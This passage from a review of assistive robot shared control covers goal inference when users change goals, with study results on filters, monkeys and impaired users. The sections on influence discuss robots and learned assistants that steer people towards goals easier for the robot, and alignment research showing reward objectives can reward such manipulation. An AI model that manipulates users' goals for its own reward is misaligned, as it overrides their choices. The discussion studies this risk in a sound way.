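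Such inputs can look like evidence of a different goal. To hold the hand over a cup while the robot pulls right, the user has to keep pushing left, and the filter may infer a cup further to the left. However, the second study had no condition without the misleading pull, and people who simply pushed towards the cup from wherever the hand was would also have compensated to some extent. The bubble game is therefore better evidence that people change strategy.

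A user model can allow for this by including the robot's own action a, so that the likelihood becomes P(u | x, g, a). If the user pushes steadily left while the robot pulls right, those pushes are then consistent with the user already being above the place they want. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its robot considers several models of how the operator reasons about the task and the robot, and chooses its help without settling on one. According to the paper, help based on a wrong model may be mistimed or too strong.

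A simpler check would be to pause the help briefly. If the user was pushing left only to resist the robot, the pushes should stop soon after the robot stops pulling. If they continue, the user probably wants something on the left.

### Robots that influence people for their own task

Some robots have a task of their own and can finish it sooner if a person changes goals. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) simulated a person and a robot arm reaching for objects on a table with two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person prefers a different type of object from the robot's, so if the robot reaches for a bottle, the person may switch to a mug and leave the robot's path clear.

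The aim is to make the robot faster, and the person's new goal may be no safer or better for them. For safety, the robot may use its influence only while it still has a way to avoid a collision. It learns this limit by training against an opponent that can choose the person's worst movement among those a prediction model rates as plausible, given the robot's plan.

| Robot and simulated person | Collisions | Average time |
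|---|---|---|
| Robot's predictions ignore its influence | 1.5% | 2.5 s |
| Robot uses its influence | 1.9% | 1.9 s |
| Same robot, person never changes goal | 1.8% | 2.0 s |
| Same robot, person always goes for the robot's target | 3.8% | 1.9 s |

The robot backs off when a stubborn person does not move aside, so it loses little. But the researchers programmed how the simulated people switch goals, so the results cannot show how often real people would give way.

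Real people also learn what to expect from a robot. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) define influence as a change in someone's behaviour that increases the robot's reward, in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. They found that this influence fades as people adapt, but lasts longer when the robot is unpredictable. Eleven people crossed paths with a drone 25 times under each of two controllers. One controller randomly varied how close people could come before the drone gave way. The drone spent significantly less time backing up with this controller than with the predictable one.

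In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove alongside an automated car that tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three versions of the car.

| Automated car | Median trust (out of 7) | Median comfort (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and accommodating | 5 | 5 |
| Switches between the two styles | 3 | 4 |
| Unpredictable and assertive | 2 | 2 |

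The switching car held drivers back about as well as the assertive one, and significantly better than the accommodating one. Drivers and merging cars compete for space, so some pressure may be necessary. An assistive arm doesn't compete with its users, so that reason for pressure doesn't apply, and its users need to predict what it will do. A robot can also influence people only to gather information. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots guide people into situations in which their actions show what they want.

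### Which goal should count

"Help the user reach their goal" is an incomplete instruction if the robot can change the goal. Suppose the user wants the left cup, which is 20 cm from their hand, while the right cup is only 8 cm away. The robot earns 30 points if the user ends up with the cup they want at that moment, and loses 1 point for each centimetre the hand moves. Helping the user reach the left cup therefore earns 10 points.

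Alternatively, the robot can first move 2 cm to the right. If the user adopts the right cup, the robot continues and earns 22 points. If not, it turns back, covers 24 cm in all and earns 6. With a probability p of a switch, the average is

22p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 16p

This exceeds 10 if p is above 25%. A user with an α of only 0.25 has a 44% chance of switching within the two steps, which gives an average of 13 points. The robot therefore does better by pushing this user towards the easier cup, although that cup's only advantage for the user is the shorter distance.

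Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI systems in general. In their model, the dynamic reward MDP, an action can change both the state of the world and the reward function by which the person judges it. They compare eight objectives. Four of them give these scores in the two-cup example, if the user would have kept the left cup as their goal without the robot:

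| Goal that counts | Help with the left cup | Successful switch to the right cup | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first goal | 10 | −8 | Ignores a genuine change of mind |
| The final goal | 10 | 22 | Rewards pushing the user to the easier cup |
| The goal at each moment | 10 | 22 | Rewards the same push |
| The goals the user would have had without the robot | 10 | −8 | The robot must estimate what would have happened, and gets no credit for improving a goal |

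The designer can also decide which goal the robot should prefer. Nikolaidis and colleagues did this by making one bottle worth 11 points and the other 10, with the disagreement penalty limiting how strongly the robot pushed for the higher-scoring bottle. Such a rule can protect users from a bad grasp, but the result depends on the designer's judgement.

Repeated use strengthens the robot's incentive to change the user's goal if the robot serves whatever goal the user has at the time. For a simple case with two reward functions and a permanent change, Carroll and colleagues proved that influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period if the new reward function allows a higher long-run average reward than was possible before. If the user in the two-cup example fetches a drink every day, the right cup earns 12 more points each time. Even if the robot lost 200 points persuading them,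 it would be ahead after 17 drinks.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives, but it can also miss the long-term costs of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases clicks today but makes people distrust the recommendations later.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that the robot's behaviour must score at least as well as doing nothing under each of the person's possible reward functions. Suppose the user would have to move 28 cm to reach the left cup without help. That scores 2 points by the left-cup goal and −28 by the right-cup goal. With the robot's help, the scores are 10 and −20, both higher, so the help passes. Switching to the right cup scores −8 by the left-cup goal, which is worse than 2, so it fails. The result is sensible here, but in several of Carroll and colleagues' examples only doing nothing passes.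 They conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious.

Ordinary hindsight optimisation gives the robot no incentive to change the user's goal, because the robot plans as if its actions had no effect on what the user wants. The robot may still change the goal by accident. The risk is greater with an assistant that learns by trial and error with real users. If the training reward counts only whether and how quickly users end up satisfied, training can reinforce any movement that nudges them to an easier goal, even though nobody programmed the assistant to model its influence on them.

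### When guidance is justified

The unstable grasp and the easier cup have the same mathematical form, but guidance is much easier to defend for the grasp. The user wants the bottle, and the grasp is only a means of getting it, so a grip that slips fails even by the user's original goal. Javdani and colleagues distinguish between an object and the various ways to grasp it. The robot can use this distinction as a practical boundary, guiding the user towards a safer grasp and leaving the choice of object to them.

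Even this limited guidance depends on the robot being right about which goal is better. In the bottle study, the researchers gave the robot this information, whereas a robot at home has to estimate whether a grip will hold. Users may also have reasons for their choice that the robot cannot detect, such as a sore wrist that makes it painful to take a cup a certain way. Javdani and colleagues also found that people often value control even when it makes them slower.

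The people who most need an assistive arm may also be the easiest for it to steer away from their own goals. The robot estimates α from joystick inputs, so it can mistake difficulty in resisting for willingness to adapt. For example, a user who would never switch goals might have a tremor that sends one in four pushes towards the robot's goal. In the grasp example, if the first push goes that way, the estimate of α rises from 0.50 to 0.63. A user who stops resisting because they are tired would also look adaptable. If the robot announced that the grip might slip and waited for an answer, the user could refuse once instead of pushing back at every step.

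## Studies in which users changed goals

Most of the tests described so far involved simulated users, people who kept one goal, or people who moved on to the next subtask after finishing the last. To test how well an assistant follows a real goal change, researchers must get people to change goals partway through a task, and they must know when each change happened.

### How to run such a test

Something has to trigger the change, and every trigger has a weakness.

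| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: the researcher asks the user to switch partway | Works with any robot and any objects | The user knows about the switch in advance and may steer differently from the start |
| Moved target: the goal jumps to another place | The computer knows the exact moment | The user reacts to a visible event and has nothing to decide |
| Free choice: the user switches for their own reasons | Closest to daily life | Researchers can't plan the changes and may not notice them |

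Users do change goals on their own in the laboratory. Players in Fern and colleagues' early trials often dropped their goals, and a participant in Huang and colleagues' assembly study reached for the robot and then decided against it. But if these changes happen by chance, two assistants being compared may face different numbers of them. A compromise is to give users a reason to switch without telling them to. For example, the left cup could turn out to be empty, or a game could raise the reward for the right one. The user would then decide whether and when to change.

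When the user switches goals also affects the result. In the earlier example, each push is three times as likely to go towards the cup the user wants as away from it. If the user switches after three left pushes, a fixed-goal filter needs four right pushes to favour the right cup, and a filter with Δ = 0.05 needs two. If the user switches after ten left pushes, they need eleven and three, respectively. A study with only early changes would therefore hide most of the difference between the two filters.

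Researchers also need a record of the true goal at every moment. Users can press a button when they switch goals, but if they press it half a second late, five correct estimates from a filter that runs ten times a second are scored as wrong. If a computer moves the target, it can log the exact moment of the change, but the measured delay then includes the time the user takes to notice and react. Researchers can measure that reaction time in trials without assistance.

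Some trials should contain no goal change. Without them, users learn to expect a change and may hold back, and researchers can't count false alarms, in which the assistant detects a change that did not happen.

Each of the usual measures can miss a failure that another one reveals:

- *Time to recover* is the time from the change until the assistant favours the new goal.
- *False alarms* are best counted per minute, in periods when the goal stays the same.
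- *Time correct* is the share of the trial in which the assistant favours the right goal with enough confidence to help.
- *Log-loss*, which Jain and Argall also used to choose β, penalises confident mistakes.
- *Task success* and *completion time* show whether better inference helps the user in the end.
- *Felt control* comes from questionnaires. It needs its own measure because, as Javdani and colleagues' fixed-goal studies showed, people do not always prefer the faster assistant.

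The two-cup example shows how time correct and log-loss can give conflicting results. Suppose the user pushes left ten times, changes goals, and then pushes right ten times. An assistant counts as confident when the goal it rates most likely leads by more than 30 points. Log-loss is calculated with natural logarithms.

| Method | Time correct after the change | Log-loss after the change |
|---|---|---|
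| Fixed-goal filter | 0% | 5.06 |
| Filter with Δ = 0.05 | 80% | 0.31 |
| No inference, always 50/50 | 0% | 0.69 |

The fixed-goal filter and the method that always rates the cups 50/50 tie on time correct, and only log-loss distinguishes them. An arm that used the fixed-goal filter would pull towards the wrong cup for most of those ten pushes, while an arm that used the 50/50 method would leave the user alone.

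### How people judge a change of course

People watching someone else also have to decide whether an odd movement is a mistake or a change of mind. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared observers' judgements with the predictions of several models. Jain and Argall later took the user model for their filter from this work.

Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and heard that it was an alien heading for a goal. The maze had three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that in some versions had a gap in it. The animation paused at chosen points, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models:

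- The *fixed-goal* model assumes one goal for the whole path and treats every detour as noise.
- The *changing-goal* model allows a new goal after each move, with probability γ.
- The *subgoal* model allows a stop on the way to a final goal.
- The *latest-move* rule looks only at where the dot has just moved. It is the changing-goal model with γ = 1.

All four use a Boltzmann model of the dot's movements. The figures below are correlations with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match. Cross-validation kept the more flexible models from gaining an unfair advantage.

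| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal, in hindsight | Experiment 3: route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | **0.97** | **0.95** | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | **0.96** |
| Latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, 16 people judged 99 animations. In one, a dot went around a wall even though a gap in it offered a shorter way to B, so people thought B was unlikely to be its goal. When the dot turned towards B, they quickly changed their answer. The changing-goal model did the same, but the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely because of the earlier detour.

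The fixed-goal model could explain such turns only by assuming that the dot often moved inefficiently. Its best-fitting β was 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model. With β = 2, a move that adds one step to the route is about 7.4 times less likely than the best move. With β = 0.5, it is only about 1.6 times less likely, so the model can infer little about the goal from any move, even an informative one.

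The latest-move rule scored 0.96 overall, against 0.97 for the changing-goal model, a small but statistically significant difference. In most animations, the latest move and the whole path pointed to the same goal. The two models' predictions differed when the dot had passed the wall and its latest moves suited A and B equally well. People who had seen the dot go around the wall instead of through the gap rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The latest-move rule, which did not take the detour into account, predicted that A and B were about equally likely.

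People thus kept relying on old evidence until new evidence clearly contradicted it. The best-fitting γ was 0.25. Since γ = 1 makes each goal independent of the one before, γ appears to be the chance per move that a goal is drawn again at random, possibly the same one. If so, with three equally likely goals, the chance that the goal actually changes (Δ) is about 0.17 per move. That rate would be very high for a joystick sampled ten times a second, but these paths were only about 13 moves long.

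The second experiment showed another 16 people the whole path and asked which goal the dot was pursuing at an earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models did poorly because they must give the same answer for every point on a path. People's answers now fitted a γ of 0.65 and a lower β, meaning that people were readier to assume both goal changes and noise. The question may have encouraged this, since asking about an earlier goal hints that the goal may have changed. Researchers who label recordings afterwards are likely to show the same bias, and their labels may contain more goal changes than an observer would have noticed at the time.

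In the third experiment, 23 people saw a dot reach a single marked goal, sometimes after a detour, and predicted its route from a new starting point. If the dot had passed through the same spot from several starting points, people expected it to do so again. The changing-goal model attributed each detour to an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more such changes. People were more confident that the spot was a subgoal when the detours were larger and more consistent. A robot could also use the size and consistency of detours to judge whether a user has changed goals or just moved on to the next subtask, but only after watching the user do the task several times.

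These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people, not how accurately it infers goals. The dots had no goals of their own, since the researchers had drawn their paths, and participants knew they were watching something that acted on purpose. The experiments are good evidence that a model that allows for goal changes describes how people interpret movement, but they did not test whether it can correctly infer a real user's goals.

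### Twelve novices and a robot arm

Jain and Argall tested both people and filters on movements with a known goal. An expert used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two to four objects in 30 recorded movements, switching to another object partway through eight of them. Twelve able-bodied novices then watched the arm replay all 30 and named the object they thought it was heading for. They could change their answer at any time or say they weren't sure.

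People found this hard. They were right more often than wrong, but they were often unsure. After a goal change they switched their answer quickly, yet they were correct for less of the time than in movements without a change. They were unsure for about the same amount of time in both cases, so their uncertainty did not indicate that the goal had changed. Uncertainty in the automatic methods did not indicate a change either, and this was true of all of them.

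The full version of the recursive filter, which uses both the arm's position and the joystick commands, was correct and confident for more of the time than the human observers. This does not show that it infers goals from movement better, because confidence was measured differently for the filter and for people. The researchers counted the filter as confident once the object it rated most likely led by 30 percentage points, or 65% to 35% with two objects. People chose their own threshold and counted as unsure until they spoke.

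The same twelve people then steered the arm themselves in four tasks, such as picking up an object or pouring into a bowl. In each task, they moved the arm to every goal once and did one extra trial in which they switched goals when instructed and pressed a button to mark when they switched. This gave 48 unassisted trials with a goal change. All the inference methods ran in the background during these trials, so they all received the same movements as input and none could influence the user.

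| Comparison | Without a goal change | With a goal change |
|---|---|---|
| Time correct | Whole-trajectory inference ahead, not significant | Recursive filter ahead, not significant |
| Log-loss | No significant difference reported | Recursive filter significantly better (p < 0.01) |

The log-loss result fits the worked example above, since whole-trajectory inference often kept assigning high probability to the old goal after a change. This method was also the quickest to reach a confident, correct answer, which is an advantage when users keep their goal. With 48 trials from 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in time correct.

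In the last part, participants repeated the tasks with assistance. They finished significantly faster and switched joystick modes less often than without it. They were also significantly faster with the full filter than with a version that used only the arm's position, but both versions allow for goal changes. Jain and Argall did not test assistance based on whole-trajectory inference, so the study does not show whether allowing for goal changes helps users finish sooner.

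Practice may also explain some of the gain, because everyone steered without help first. If participants used the two versions in the order the paper lists them, practice would also have favoured the full filter.

### Users with motor impairments

For his dissertation, Jain ran a larger version of the study with 24 people without motor impairments and 6 with them. Of those six, four had a spinal cord injury, one had muscular dystrophy and one had cerebral palsy. In each group, half used a three-axis joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device. The tasks and the instructed goal changes were the same, but each user had their own value of β, fitted to a training task.

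After a goal change, the full filter again had a better log-loss than whole-trajectory inference:

| Group | Device | Difference in log-loss after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Without motor impairments | Joystick | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Without motor impairments | Sip-and-puff | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| With motor impairments | Sip-and-puff | Significant (p < 0.05) |
| With motor impairments | Joystick | Same direction, not significant |

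Whole-trajectory inference generally failed to recover after the user changed goals, especially with more than two objects. But every method, including the filter designed for changes, had a worse log-loss in trials with a change than in trials without one.

Whole-trajectory inference did worse for the three impaired users with a joystick than for unimpaired users of the same device. In trials without a goal change, adding the impaired users' joystick commands to the filter gave no better log-loss than using the arm's position alone. This is surprising because the joystick controls three movements at once and the sip-and-puff device only one, so its signals should reveal more about the goal. They probably did for unimpaired users, whose fitted β was higher with the joystick. Jain suggests that a tremor or limited hand movement makes a joystick noisier than a device that needs only breath.

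Fitting β to each user seems worthwhile, because log-loss across the study was significantly lower with a person's own β than with the values fitted to other people. The study did not test whether users with noisier signals would also have done better with a lower Δ.

Assistance reduced completion time and mode switches for all groups. The six impaired users rated the full filter on a seven-point scale, on which Jain treats higher ratings as better. With the joystick, they gave it 6.4 for inferring the right goal and 6.9 for usefulness. With sip-and-puff, they gave it 6.3 and 6.6. He lists no survey item about whether they felt in control.

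Three impaired users tested each device, and each changed goals four times in the trials without assistance, so one unusual person could have decided the result. The completion times are averaged over all trials, so they show that the assistance was useful overall but not how much of the benefit remained when someone switched goals.

### An assistant that helped until the target moved

Song and colleagues directly measured task success after users changed goals and found that their assistant lowered it. Their system, Robot Trajectron V2, predicts several possible paths from the recent movement and a map of goals and obstacles, then combines this prediction with the user's latest command. The robot's share of control has no fixed limit. The more certain the prediction, the less a conflicting command can change the movement.

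In the tests, people used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot on a screen, and monkeys steered it through electrodes implanted in their brains. A monkey's trial failed if it took longer than ten seconds.

| Task | Who steered | Trials | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, keyboard | 26 people | 20 per person with each method | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Fixed target behind an obstacle | 2 monkeys | 1,976 | 42.0% | 71.5% |
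| Fixed target, obstacle appears on the way | 1 monkey | 1,058 | 57.1% | 79.4% |
| Target moves on the way | 1 monkey | 1,786 | 79.7% | 67.4% |

In the last task, the target jumped to another place once the robot had covered about 40–60% of the distance to it. The success rate fell from 79.7% to 67.4%, a drop of 12.3 percentage points. Song and colleagues give the loss as 15.4%, which is relative to the 79.7% rate. Trials with and without help were mixed at random within each session, so practice and tiredness are unlikely to explain the difference. If the trials are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 8 to 16 points, so chance is also an unlikely explanation for this animal.

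The cause was the assistant's confidence in the old target. When the monkey turned late after the jump, the assistant had already settled on the old target and overrode the commands, whereas after a quick reaction its estimate was still uncertain and it followed the new direction. Some failures in the obstacle tasks had the same cause. In these, the monkey first steered to the wrong place, corrected itself late and could not steer away.

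The training data probably made this worse. The system learned from 900,000 simulated paths, each planned to one goal, and its fine-tuning data came from monkeys steering to targets that stayed put. These paths included many obstacles but no changes of goal, so they gave the model little basis for predicting one after a long, steady approach. In this respect it resembles a filter with a Δ close to zero, although nobody set that value. Two natural remedies, which the study did not test, would be to add paths with a change of goal to the training data and to cap the robot's control, as Jain and Argall did at 70%.

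The goal change alone may not explain why a gain of 22 or 30 points in the table became a loss of 12, because the tasks also differ in other ways. The moved-target task appears to have had no obstacles, and avoiding obstacles was much of what the assistant did well. The assistant took over completely for three updates whenever a command would have caused a collision. The monkey also succeeded more often on its own in the moved-target task, which left less room for improvement.

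Song and colleagues included some trials in which the target did not move, so that the monkey would not always expect a jump, but they left these trials out of the analysis. Their results therefore don't show whether help was useful in this task when the target stayed the same, or how often the assistant wrongly followed a stray command.

An assistant that lowers success when the goal changes can still do more good than harm overall. Suppose help lowers success by 12.3 points in trials with a change and raises it by 22.3 points in all others, as in the task with the appearing obstacle. Average success then rises as long as fewer than 64% of trials contain a change. If the gain in the other trials is only 2.7 points, as in the keyboard study, the limit is 18%. These calculations combine results from different tasks and even different species, so they are only an illustration. They suggest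 that goal changes matter most for users who already manage fairly well without help.

A monkey that sees a target jump has a clear signal and nothing to weigh up, unlike a person who decides they want a different cup. The person may slow down or hesitate first, which could give an assistant more warning, or may drift towards the new goal so gradually that the assistant gets less warning.

### Objects on the way to the goal

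In the keyboard study, people's targets never changed, but a fixed-goal assistant still had much the same problem. For comparison, Song and colleagues combined hindsight optimisation with virtual forces that pull the robot towards likely goals and push it away from obstacles. Each participant had to reach one target, and the other possible goals on the screen were distractors.

The comparison method sometimes pulled the robot to a distractor near the target. If a distractor lay on the way to the target, the method treated it as the goal and held the robot there while the user tried to drive on. Passing an object looks the same to the assistant as heading for it and then changing goals, because all the earlier commands fit the nearer object and only the latest ones point beyond it. An assistant that handles goal changes well should therefore also help users who never change goals but have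 to steer past objects they don't want.

| | No help | Hindsight optimisation with virtual forces | Robot Trajectron V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 94.6% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| Collisions | 5.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Ran out of inputs | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Participants who liked it best | 6 | 1 | 19 |

Participants felt significantly less in control with hindsight optimisation than with no help, and some called its assistance too aggressive. They also felt less safe, although they had about as many collisions as without help. Success rates with and without the assistance were almost equal, so measuring task success alone would not have shown these differences.

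The result is weaker evidence about hindsight optimisation in general. The researchers chose how strong the virtual forces were, and some of the trouble came from the forces around obstacles, which made the robot bounce back and forth in narrow gaps. Javdani and colleagues' version also penalises the robot for departing from the user's command, but this version's formula has no such term. Three participants thought they might have come to prefer this version with more practice.

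Every failed trial with Robot Trajectron V2 ended because the user ran out of the 100 inputs allowed. In some of these trials, the assistant was overconfident about a distractor and trapped the robot beside it. In others, it kept the user from choosing a different way around an obstacle.

### Detected changes without a record of real ones

A detector can look sensitive to goal changes simply because it reports many of them. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* looks for sudden jumps in the operator's hand movements, and its data are useful for checking this problem because they include a task with only one goal. The data come from three earlier studies in which 25 operators controlled a robot by moving a hand in front of a camera. They reached for a single object in 360 recordings, and in the other 240 they picked up an object and put it down elsewhere,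 which gave them two goals.

The paper gives these averages per recording:

| What the method counts | One goal | Two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps in the movement | 10.5 | 16.6 |
| Changes in which known goal is nearest to the hand | None | 11.8 |
| Goal switches, choosing among known goals | None | 28.8 |
| Goal switches, with goals left open | 210 | 474 |

A method with only one possible goal cannot switch, so the zeros in the middle rows are not evidence of good performance. In the bottom row's mode, the estimated goal is a point that keeps following the hand to wherever it seems to settle, so the 210 switches mostly reflect movements of that estimate rather than false alarms in the usual sense.

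In the single-goal recordings in the top row, an assistant that treated every jump as a goal change would have been wrong about ten times per recording. The count for two known goals is also far too high. If operators went from picking up to putting down once per recording, at most one of the 28.8 switches was real. Even choosing the nearest goal produced about twelve switches.

Jumps were more common with two goals than with one, as expected if they marked goal changes. But the single-goal recordings were also shorter, so there was less time for jumps. The paper does not compare the jumps with labelled changes, so it is unclear whether jumps are more likely at a real change than at other times. If each recording had included a marked change, the researchers could have counted the jumps within, say, a second of it. Dividing the number of remaining jumps by the length of the recording would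 then give the false-alarm rate.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Participants | Type of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 16, 16 and 23 observers | Animated dots that changed course or made detours | The changing-goal model matched people best for current and earlier goals, the subgoal model for new routes |
| Jain and Argall, watching | 12 able-bodied novices | Switch in 8 of 30 recorded arm movements | People were correct for less of the time after a switch, but no more often unsure |
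| Jain and Argall, steering | The same 12 | On instruction | After a change, the recursive filter beat whole-trajectory inference on log-loss but not significantly on time correct |
| Jain | 24 people without and 6 with motor impairments | On instruction | Significantly better log-loss after a change in three of four groups |
| Song and colleagues, brain implant | 1 monkey | Target moved partway | 67.4% success with help, 79.7% without |
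| Song and colleagues, keyboard | 26 people | None, but distractors near or on the way | Hindsight optimisation was drawn to distractors; 19 people preferred Robot Trajectron V2 |
| *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* | 25 operators | None in one task, pick-up to put-down in the other; no labels | About 10 jumps per recording even with a single goal |
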